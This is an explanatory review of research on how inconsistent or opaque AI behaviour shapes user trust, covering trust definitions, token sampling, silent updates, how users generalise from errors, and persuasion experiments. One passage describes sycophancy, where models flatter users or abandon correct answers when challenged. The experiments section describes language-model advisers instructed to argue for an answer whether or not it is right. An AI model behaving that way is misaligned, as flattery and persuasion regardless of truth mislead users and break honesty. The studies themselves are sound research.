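# How opaque or inconsistent AI behaviour affects user trust

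## What trust in an AI system means and what makes behaviour opaque or inconsistent

Trust in an AI system is a user's willingness to depend on it when a wrong outcome would leave them worse off. Engineers and psychologists first studied such trust in autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers, and much of the vocabulary still comes from that work. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, add a difficulty because they can answer the same question differently at different times, often with nothing on the screen to explain why.

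An AI system's perceived trustworthiness is made up of a user's views on its ability, reliability and intent, and the user can be wrong about any of them. For example, a traveller might ask an assistant whether her insurance covers a missed connection and be told yes, then ask again in the same words the next morning and be told no. She might doubt the assistant's ability and decide that it cannot interpret an insurance policy at all. She might decide that it can, but not every time, and doubt its reliability, meaning whether it performs the same way each time under the same conditions. Or she might wonder whether the first answer was meant to please her, or whether the company changed something overnight. These are doubts about intent, meaning what she thinks the system or the company behind it is trying to do.

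### Definitions of trust

The most widely used definition of trust concerns colleagues and managers rather than machines. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to risk harm from another party's actions because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Vulnerability is essential to this definition because a person with nothing to lose does not need to trust. The definition also requires only willingness, so someone can trust without ever taking the risk.

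Mayer and colleagues named three grounds for trust. Ability is skill in a particular domain; benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive; and integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. They also argued that predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, and for that reason nobody trusts him with it. By the same argument, an AI assistant that always gave the same self-serving answers would be consistent but would not deserve trust.

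Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines. They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or an automated system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Trust does not always lead to reliance. A plant operator may trust an automatic controller and still run the process by hand, because there is no time to switch the automation on or because doing so is more trouble than it saves. They grouped the grounds for trust into performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

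The two accounts treat inconsistency differently. Lee and See class reliability as part of performance, along with ability. Mayer and colleagues count the consistency of someone's past actions towards integrity, so an erratic colleague may look unprincipled as well as unskilled. Whether users see a chatbot that contradicts itself only as less capable or also as less principled is an empirical question, which is a good reason to treat reliability as a separate judgement.

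In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, on the same tasks. They scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because its user can predict the outcome. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts scores 0, and one that succeeds on nine in ten scores 0.64. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the researchers found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, a broader measure that also includes how well agents withstand changed conditions and how well their stated confidence predicts success.

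### Judging, trusting and acting

People use "trust" in an AI system to mean several different things. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), describes them as a sequence in which a user judges how trustworthy the system is, becomes more or less willing to rely on it, and then acts or doesn't act on its output. No step guarantees the next. Some people say they trust a system but avoid using it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or because the stakes are high. Others call AI untrustworthy but still change their minds on its advice.

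Everett and colleagues also distinguish performance trust, which is confidence that the system works, from moral trust, which is confidence that it is ethical and sincere. Moral trust can be missing even where performance trust is high. For example, people strongly disapprove of autonomous weapons largely because they see them as less moral than soldiers, even though the weapons might well be more efficient. In the insurance case, a user who thinks the system misreads policies has less performance trust, while a user who thinks it was flattering them has less moral trust. Better accuracy would address the first concern but might not help with the second.

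Some philosophers argue that it is a confusion to speak of trusting an AI system, because genuine trust requires a partner capable of good will or commitment. On this view, people can rely on an AI system as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it. Everett and colleagues reply that even if the philosophers are right, whether people *treat* AI systems as things to trust is a different question, and the evidence suggests that they do. In one preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

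### Why measures of trust disagree

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it, counting how often they follow a system's advice, or seeing whether they hand a task over to it.

Studies that ask users about trust usually use a rating scale, and the scales cover different things. Everett and colleagues list twelve, ranging from 3 to 40 items, and only six include items on both performance and morality. On one widely used scale, respondents rate the statement "The system is deceptive", while a three-item scale uses only statements such as "The AI assistant is reliable". A study that used only the short scale could miss a sharp fall in how honest users think a company is. Many scales also mix questions about the system's qualities with questions about the user's willingness to rely on it, so one score can combine perceived trustworthiness with trust.

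Counting how often users agree with advice avoids self-report, but a user who accepts an answer may already have held the same view, and the count does not show whether the answer was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore distinguish reliance from appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is overreliance. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively and excluded those that reported only accuracy, agreement or switched decisions. Twenty of the 22 used a sequential design, in which participants typically answer alone, see the advice and then answer again. This lets researchers distinguish people who were swayed by the advice from people who already agreed with it.

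Delegation means using the system's output in place of one's own, and it depends on the user as much as on the machine. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) draws on a classic account in which people compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves and tend to delegate when their trust is greater. An unsure user may therefore delegate to a system that a confident user with the same opinion of it would ignore.

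People can have a low opinion of an AI system and still use it heavily. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of made-up facts and weak mathematics, but relied heavily on AI because it was available. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." A drop in ratings after erratic behaviour is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped acting on the output, and continued use is equally weak evidence of trust.

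### Raising trust and calibrating it

None of these measures alone shows whether the user's trust is warranted. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that an assistant that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time when nobody told them whether their answers were right. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the system performs. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted an automated navigation system and failed to step in when it malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators distrusted automatic controllers and rejected them, losing the benefits.

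Lee and See also consider whether trust is calibrated to particular functions and to changes over time. A user might, for example, trust an assistant to translate a letter but not to add up a column of figures. It is hard for users to adjust their trust over time when they do not know that the system has changed.

The distinction matters for inconsistency because a contradiction is ambiguous evidence about accuracy. Suppose an assistant gets yes-or-no questions right nine times in ten, and its errors on repeated attempts are independent. It will contradict itself on 18% of the questions that a user asks twice. A user who abandons it after one contradiction may now trust it too little. An assistant that is wrong every time never contradicts itself, so its users get no such warning. A design change that hides variation could therefore raise trust while making it less well calibrated. Everett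 and colleagues make the general point that readers can easily take research on what increases trust as a recipe for systems that people trust more, whether or not the systems deserve it.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Random sampling is the most direct cause of inconsistent behaviour. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the example of a toy customer-service agent with four possible next tokens. Their scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking for clarification, and −1.0 for denying the request. Raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their sum gives probabilities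 of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Roughly one run in three therefore begins with something other than looking up the order. The model computes each new token from all the text so far, including the tokens it has already picked, so a small early difference can lead to a different decision about a refund.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of token. The system divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. In the toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading option's probability to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 45%. At zero, by convention, the system takes the highest-scoring token.

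Even that does not guarantee identical answers. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can determine which one the model picks. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that a person who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get different replies solely because other people's requests were different. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested repeated identical prompts at temperature zero and found that gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs and llama3.1-8b in about 9%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced new text. These are small, older models, and the count includes any change of wording, so it is weak evidence of how often the *substance* of an answer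 changed.

Wording is another cause. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" mean the same thing, but they are different inputs and can lead to different scores. According to earlier research summarised in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), paraphrasing a test question changes individual answers even when average accuracy holds steady. A steady average is little comfort to users, who see only individual answers. Sensitivity to wording varies, though. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a check on 262 reworded prompts, which two other models had screened for equivalent meaning, and found no statistically reliable shift in the decision pattern under study across four recent models.

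A model can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one when a user objects, even if the user supplies no new facts. To the user, this looks much like the correction of a real mistake. A reply such as "Are you sure?" becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next answer, which changes the probabilities of possible responses. Models also tend to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, which is known as sycophancy. This is partly because developers train them on human ratings, and raters often like agreement.

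When a user asks the same question twice, someone may have changed a setting between the attempts, or the product may have added a remembered detail from an earlier chat, retrieved a different document, or lost access to a tool. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the second call then does not repeat the first, because the model receives different text. The model itself may also differ. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that providers may roll out new versions under the same name. Some products also route each message to one of several models, for instance sending a question that looks easy to a cheaper one. Two nearly identical questions can then go to models of unequal ability within the same product.

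### What users cannot see

Users who encounter such variation usually have little information to explain it, because the model's reasoning is largely hidden from them. A model computes its answer through a vast number of arithmetic operations, which even its developers cannot simply read as reasons. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a product may show that text, summarize it or hide it.

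AI agents take steps that users do not see. An agent plans, calls a tool such as a search engine or a customer database, reads the result, updates its working record and repeats the cycle. A user who sees only the final message cannot tell whether an error came from a poor search, a tool that timed out or the model misreading the result.

Undisclosed rules give users more reason to question a company's intent. Companies commonly place hidden instructions before a conversation and set policies on what the system may discuss. When an answer is oddly vague, a user who does not know the rules has to guess whether the assistant could not answer or was not allowed to. A user who guesses that it was not allowed to is judging the company's motives rather than the system's ability.

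Unannounced changes to the model or its rules are even harder to detect, because users may not know to look for them. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026), which adapts a theory of human development to people's dealings with chatbots, classes silent updates and content policies among forces "invisible to the user and authored entirely by others". The framework is theoretical and does not measure how such changes affect trust. But it does explain why users can blame the wrong cause, because they notice that the assistant behaves differently without knowing of any event that changed it.

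If inconsistent behaviour means behaviour that differs between like cases for no reason the user can see, then opacity also helps turn ordinary variation into inconsistency. The traveller would still have had the same two answers, but also a reason to prefer the second, if the assistant had told her that an overnight update now made it check a policy's exclusions. Such an explanation is a form of transparency, which means showing users what a system did, why, how certain its answer is, or what has changed in it. It is less clear whether transparency also increases trust. Everett and colleagues cite studies with mixed results on making a system's inner workings understandable.

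## Theory: how people infer ability, reliability and intent from behaviour

Users infer an AI system's ability, reliability and purpose from what the system does and what its maker tells them, because they cannot observe these qualities directly. The effect of transparency therefore depends partly on what users would have concluded without it.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See's three grounds for trust are performance (what a system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it), and users judge each from different evidence. They judge performance by how often the answers are right and whether they stay right when asked for again. They can judge process, including whether the system's methods suit the situation, from the steps it displays, the sources it cites and how it treats similar cases. Purpose also covers whether the present use is one the designers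 intended.

Users learn about an AI system's purpose mainly from what the company says, but they can also look at who gains from its errors. If every mistake by an insurer's assistant saved the insurer money, the traveller with the missed connection would have reason to doubt its purpose, whereas a mix of mistakes, some favouring the insurer and some favouring customers, would give her reason to doubt its ability.

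Most users see little besides a system's results and have to infer the rest. According to Lee and See, a person who watches a system perform draws conclusions about how it works, and from those about what its designers wanted. People who know a system's purpose can also use it to predict how the system will perform. New users may have only the purpose to go on. In one experiment that Lee and See review, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of faith in it.

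Trust suffers when these inferences conflict. Lee and See cite research on managers showing that it is particularly damaging when a manager's actions don't match the intentions they convey. They also note that trust with only one basis tends to be fragile, and that trust based only on reliable results is more fragile than trust based on an understanding of motives. A user who knows only that a chatbot's answers have been right so far has no other reason to trust it when one is wrong.

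The scheme fits chatbots imperfectly. Automation has no intentions of its own, although Lee and See point out that it embodies its designers' intentions and that people may attribute motives to a machine that talks. Fabes and colleagues add that researchers developed the scheme for systems with bounded tasks and outputs that are fairly easy to measure. A chatbot's tasks are open-ended, and a chatbot with memory changes in response to its user, so two people can have different evidence about the same product. People also weigh the evidence less carefully than the scheme might suggest. According to Everett and colleagues, people form impressions of competence and morality quickly, from minimal cues, and even disagree about how accurate a system is.

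### Generalising from one task to another

Nobody can test a general-purpose system on everything, so users extrapolate from the tasks they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people do this. Survey participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, then estimated again. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

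In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people did not change their expectations for one question after seeing an answer to the other. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter. In one pair, the model predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colour would have little effect on people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to change them.

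Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people judge an AI system much as an examiner judges a student, by assuming that a single underlying ability drives success on every task in a domain. Under that assumption, a failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than a failure on a hard one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong assistant fails 2% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while a weak assistant fails 20% and 80%. A user who initially thinks the two equally likely should put the chance that she has the weak one at 62% after seeing it fail a hard task, or 91% after seeing it fail an easy one.

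This is sound reasoning if "easy" means easy for the system, but users mostly know what is easy for people. Dreyfuss and Raux call the substitution human projection and write it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

Here λ ranges from 0, for a user who knows exactly which tasks are hard for the system, to 1, for a user who judges the system entirely by human standards.

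They tested the idea on 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests. A 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, against 67% for the average person, and its success was not correlated with how hard people found the problems. Participants nevertheless expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and about 65% of the hardest. The researchers then showed each participant one result and measured how much it changed their expectations for another problem. They estimated by regression that a failure on a problem that 10% of people get wrong lowered expectations by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on one that 80% get wrong. When participants were judging a human test-taker, the difference was about 11 points. People therefore seem to apply the human standard to AI systems too, but less strongly than to each other.

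The same habit affects how people interpret mistakes that the difficulty of the task doesn't obviously explain. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real failures by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were more understandable than others. In their example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one (more understandable) or a discussion of baby food (less so). Trust fell 75% further among those who saw the stranger errors, and 39% of them then chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Dewey was highly accurate overall, so the stranger errors led people to think worse of it than its record justified. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation: Not all misses are alike* (2025) applies similar reasoning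 to cameras on driverless trains. It suggests that people may forgive a missed object that was far away or badly lit, but that some AI mistakes are puzzling because they violate human expectations.

A failure may not show that the system lacks the ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A child can fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because she misreads the question, and a language model can similarly fail because of the format of the prompt or the way the system splits words into tokens. The traveller who concludes from one bad answer that her assistant cannot read a policy may be mistaking poor performance for a lack of competence.

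### When generalising goes wrong

Projection can also produce too much trust. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees it handle the harder subject will probably trust it with the easier one too, and may end up with more errors than if she had used a weaker model that could only do arithmetic. They also scored eight real models on how well they matched the expectations generated by their prediction model. GPT-4 scored best for users willing to rely on an answer they thought at least 50% likely to be right, but worst for users who required 99%. At the 99% level, scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so this is weak evidence that more capable models mislead cautious users.

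Dreyfuss and Raux show why experience may not correct the error. A user who believes in a single underlying ability and sees the system beat people on hard tasks will infer that it must beat them on easy ones too. Their model predicts all-or-nothing adoption, even when using the system for only some tasks would work better. To test this, they had participants make 60 choices between a person and an AI system. People did better on one set of problems (78% against 66%) and the system did better on the other (66% against 23%). At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15% when it was presented as a black box. The share who divided the work correctly was 55% in the human-like group and 73% in the black-box group. Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the result suggests that a human-like presentation encourages users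 to apply the wrong standard.

How widely people generalise is less settled. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. But in the industrial studies that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. The difference may be that operators can see that a plant's controllers are separate, whereas a chatbot presents translation, arithmetic and legal advice under one name. Perceived similarity probably matters too, since Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see mathematics and physics as more closely related than mathematics and literature.

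Some users seek out easy tasks, which gives those tasks more influence over how they judge an AI. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), some participants tested their AI partner on turns where the right move seemed obvious, hoping to learn when to rely on it later. Such a test takes little effort because the user can spot an error at once. But it works only if success on obvious cases predicts success elsewhere, and *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that human intuitions about how AI performance carries over between tasks are badly wrong.

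The prediction about easy failures also failed one direct test. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with each success earning them 50 cents. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI performance slightly more than errors on hard ones.

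Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends on both how clearly users can see where a tool fails and whether the pattern of failures matches what they expected. For example, people readily use calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic but useless at conversation. The diagrams in the experiment ran roughly in order of difficulty, so participants could easily spot either pattern. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people respond to a chatbot when its failures are strange and it is hard to tell where they will occur.

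### What predictable failure is worth

The pattern of failures matters even when accuracy is the same. In an example with invented numbers, two assistants each get 80 of 100 tasks right. One fails only on a recognisable group of 20, such as tasks involving dates, while the other fails at random. Checking a task takes 1 minute and always catches an error, and an uncaught error wastes 10 minutes.

The first assistant's user checks the 20 suspect tasks, which takes 20 minutes. The second assistant's user doesn't know which tasks to check. She would lose 200 minutes to uncaught errors if she checked none, so she does best to check all 100, which takes 100 minutes. The unpredictable assistant would have to be right 98% of the time to take as little of her time as the predictable one, since she would also lose 20 minutes to two uncaught errors in 100 tasks. The predictable assistant's advantage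 shrinks as uncaught errors waste less time, and it disappears when an uncaught error wastes no more time than a check takes.

A user gets this benefit only if she knows the pattern. If she has not noticed that the failures all involve dates, she is in the same position as the second user, and telling her this would save her 80 minutes.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, develops the point mathematically. He treats a system's knowledge as scattered points, with errors growing in the gaps between them, and compares the gaps to the spans between a bridge's pylons. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average she experiences is 6.8 metres. Users likewise meet a system's weak areas more often than the average gap would suggest. Someone who cannot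 tolerate spans above 6 metres should stay off the bridge unless she can see the pylons and use only the short spans. Gans concludes that knowing where a system is reliable can make it worth using even when blind use would be a mistake, and that this knowledge matters less once the system is good enough to use blindly.

There is some evidence that people respond to predictability in this way. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results hurt trust more than a large but constant error, and that people relied on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied a system's "error boundary", the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Their experiments showed that the boundary's simplicity and randomness affect how well users understand the system and how well the person and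 the system perform together. Lee and See suggest that simpler, less capable automation may sometimes be better if users can understand it.

### How much one failure should count

Another example, again with invented numbers, shows how much a single error should change a user's estimate of an AI's success rate. Suppose she starts with a uniform prior, meaning she considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before seeing any results. After *s* successes and *f* failures, her best estimate is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). After nine successes, it is 10/11, or 91%. One failure then lowers it to 10/12, or 83%.

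A drop of about 8 points is therefore reasonable for someone with so little experience. A user who had seen 99 successes would lower their estimate only from 99% to 98%. The calculation treats all tasks as equally informative, but a failure on a task that really is easy for the system could justify a larger drop.

The order of results makes no difference here as long as the system stays the same. A user who sees the failure first and then nine successes also ends at 83%. But if the system may have changed, old results are weaker evidence about the current version, and recent errors should count for more. If the user gives each result four-fifths of the weight of the next one, her estimate is 69% when the failure came last and 82% when it came first. A strong reaction to a recent error may therefore be reasonable when a product changes without notice.

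Real users do give recent faults more weight, according to Lee and See. After a temporary fault, trust drops most at first, and then the effect fades. After a permanent fault, trust keeps declining until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. But operators who first encounter a system when it is unreliable can also trust it less even after it improves. One possible reason is that people stop using a system they distrust and so never see that it has improved, whereas the formula assumes that they keep seeing results.

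### Error or deliberate restriction

Doubts about intent follow the same logic, but they depend much more on what the user already believes. Suppose an assistant gives a poor answer without explanation, and the user considers two possible causes, an ordinary error or a deliberate restriction by the company. If such an answer is twice as likely under deliberate restriction as under ordinary error, seeing one should double the odds she gives to restriction.

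A user with a prior suspicion of 5% starts with odds of 1 to 19. A failure that doubles those odds raises them to 2 to 19, or about 10%. A user who starts at 30% has odds of 3 to 7, which become 6 to 7, or about 46%. The same failure leaves the first user with little suspicion and the second near even odds, although both have reasoned correctly. After a second, independent failure of the same kind, they would be at 17% and 63%. Disagreement over a company's motives, such as the accusations of sabotage that followed hidden limits in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, therefore doesn't prove that either side has misread the evidence.

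The cause of a failure matters to users even when the damage is identical. Lee and See cite an experiment in which intentional sabotage affected trust differently from hardware or software failures. Self-interest may also bias users' judgement. Everett and colleagues report that people are less likely to see an AI system as unjust when they benefit from its unfair decision.

### What the theory predicts about transparency

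Accurate information about performance should lower trust among users who had overestimated an AI system and raise it among those who had underestimated it. Suppose a company truthfully reports that its assistant got 800 of 1,000 similar tasks right. A user who has seen nine successes and no failures should lower her estimate of its success rate from 91% to 80%, while one who has seen two failures and no successes should raise hers from 25% to 80%. If a study had about five users of the first kind for every one of the second, average trust would barely change. An experiment that finds little effect on average trust may therefore have tested a disclosure that made individual users' estimates more accurate, which could help explain some of the mixed results on transparency.

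Information about *where* a system fails should instead increase reliance on the tasks the system does well and reduce it on the others, so a single question about overall trust could miss both changes. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers provide this information by telling users how a system performs on particular subgroups of cases. In the example with the two assistants, this would help the user of the predictable one but not the user of the other, because random failures have no pattern to disclose.

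Announcing an update should reduce users' confidence at first, even if the new version is better. A user who has seen nine successes has less reason to rely on that record once she learns that the company has replaced the model. If she discarded the record entirely, her estimate would return from 91% to 50%. A silent update would leave her more confident, but her confidence would be based on evidence about the old model. Companies therefore have a short-term reason not to announce updates, although users who discover a change later may think worse of the company's intentions.

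Disclosing restrictions should reduce suspicion about unrelated failures. Suppose the company displays a notice for nine in ten of the failures that its restrictions cause. A failure without a notice is then only a fifth as likely under restriction as under ordinary error, instead of twice as likely. After seeing one, the user's suspicion should fall from 30% to about 8%, rather than rise to 46%. This depends on her believing that the notices are honest. If she learns that the company has withheld notices, an unexplained failure becomes suspicious again.

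Transparency misleads people when it persuades them without informing them. An explanation is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers come with such explanations more often than wrong ones do. The same test applies to a statement of confidence, or to a company's assurance that it cares about users' interests, which the company might give even if it were false. People do not reliably apply this test. Lee and See report that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures, and that a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy.

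Suppose the assistant that fails at random begins to add a fluent explanation to every answer, right or wrong. Its accuracy is still 80%, but its user now believes it is 95%. She stops checking its answers, because a 5% chance of losing 10 minutes is an expected loss of 30 seconds, and a check takes 1 minute. She now loses an average of 200 minutes per 100 tasks, up from the 100 minutes she spent on checking.

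## Experiments on errors and on how the system responds to them

*Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known finding on machine errors and trust, which is that people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes tended to abandon it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, note that people gave up on the algorithm more readily than on a human who made the same errors. One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so they take a single mistake as a sign that the whole system is defective, whereas they put a person's mistake down to circumstances.

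In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found an apparently opposite effect. People gave more weight to identical advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person. This held for visual estimates, geopolitical forecasts, business predictions and social judgements. Han and Ko suggest that the two findings apply at different stages. In their account, people who have not yet seen a system perform rely on a general belief that machines are good at analysis, and the aversion begins once they see an error.

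Their own first experiment supports the first half of this account. They gave 189 South Korean adults who had invested in funds a recommendation that was attributed either to certified experts with more than ten years' experience or to an AI adviser, but was otherwise the same. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 4.79 for the AI and 4.44 for the experts, and the product's level of risk made no reliable difference. None of the participants had seen either adviser perform, so their higher trust in the AI was based entirely on expectations.

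### One mistake in fourteen images

How much a single visible error lowers trust depends on the kind of error. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine they were either a military operator looking for threats or a social media moderator protecting teenagers. Each participant saw 14 images labelled by an AI system, said whether they agreed with each label, and then saw the correct one. Some groups saw no mistakes. The others saw one, in which the system flagged something harmless as dangerous. This mistake came first, last or at a random point in between. The researchers had used ratings from another 117 people to sort the possible mistakes into severe and mild ones.

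Participants then rated the system on a 12-item trust questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5. The group averages were as follows.

| | No mistake | Mistake first | Mistake at a random point | Mistake last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3.40 | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 |
| Mild | 3.26 | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 |

(The paper's text gives 3.35 instead of 3.30 for a mild mistake at the end.)

Average trust across each row was 3.03 for severe mistakes and 3.27 for mild ones, a statistically significant difference. These averages understate the effect because a quarter of the groups in each row saw no mistake. Excluding those groups, the averages are about 2.92 and 3.27. People who saw a mild mistake trusted the system about as much as people who saw none, regardless of when the mistake occurred. One error in 14 is therefore not enough by itself to cause the collapse in trust that the work on algorithm aversion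 might suggest.

It is reasonable for the severity of a mistake to affect trust. The system was equally accurate in every group that saw a mistake, but a severe mistake shows the user how much harm could come from depending on the system. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." It is harder to justify letting the timing of a mistake affect trust, because the theory of inference from past results shows that the order of successes and failures gives a user no information about a system that has stayed the same.

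The evidence that timing matters is also weaker than the table suggests. Freel and colleagues found five significant differences between pairs of groups, all between a group that saw a severe mistake at the end and a group that saw a mild mistake or none. None was between severe mistakes at the end and severe mistakes at the beginning. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no mistake, the effect of timing was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the tendency for late mistakes to do more harm when they were severe was no longer significant (p = 0.08). The earlier robot experiments that the paper reviews disagree with each other. In one, failures at the end of a task hurt trust most, and in another, severe errors at the beginning did.

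All five significant differences were in the military setting. There, average trust after a severe mistake at the end was 0.85 points lower than in the matching group that saw no mistakes. In the social media setting the gap was 0.55, which was not significant, but with only about 23 people in each of the 16 groups, the experiment may have been too small to detect a gap of that size. The overall analysis also found no reliable sign that severity and timing worked differently in the two settings (p = 0.58). Some of the written comments do suggest that people forgive severe errors more easily when less is at stake. A participant who saw the first image mislabelled in the social media setting described the system as going from bad to surprisingly good, while participants who saw an early severe mistake in the military setting were more likely to stay cautious.

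Freel and colleagues measured trust only once, straight after the last image, so late mistakes were still recent at that point. If the effect is real, a product could raise trust without becoming more accurate by putting its best answers last. The researchers raise this possibility but did not test it.

### When nobody marks the answers

Participants in that experiment learned the right answer after every image. Chatbot users rarely do, because they tend to ask about things they don't already know. Advice about money or diet may take months to prove wrong, and a job application can fail for many reasons besides a bad cover letter. Jones and colleagues tested what happens to trust without such feedback, in four experiments whose hypotheses and designs they registered in advance.

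Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. Students got about half of the questions right, which is no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. The adviser was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

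In experiment 1, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. Experiment 2 was the same but without this feedback. In both, the fifth question was one that the participant had been unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder by using, as the fifth question, the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so anyone who switched gave up a right answer. Some participants in this experiment had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer. Experiment 4 gave everyone feedback and compared an AI adviser with a human one.

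The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question after a conversation, grouped by the adviser's record on the first four.

| Experiment | People | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
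| 3 | 97 students | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 US adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human adviser | 123 US adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

With feedback, people followed an adviser with a good record much more than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference. In experiment 3, there was a 10-point gap in favour of the adviser that had been wrong four times out of four, but it was not statistically significant.

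The percentages are not comparable between experiments, because the share of people who would have changed their answers anyway differed. Jones and colleagues estimated this chance rate as (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's confidence in their original answer on a scale from 0 to 1, so the rate falls from 50% with no confidence to zero with certainty. On the fifth question, it was about 40% in experiment 1 and about 3% in experiment 3. The always-wrong adviser's 61% in experiment 1 is therefore less dramatic than it looks, although it was still well above chance. Its 21% in experiment 3 was not reliably above chance.

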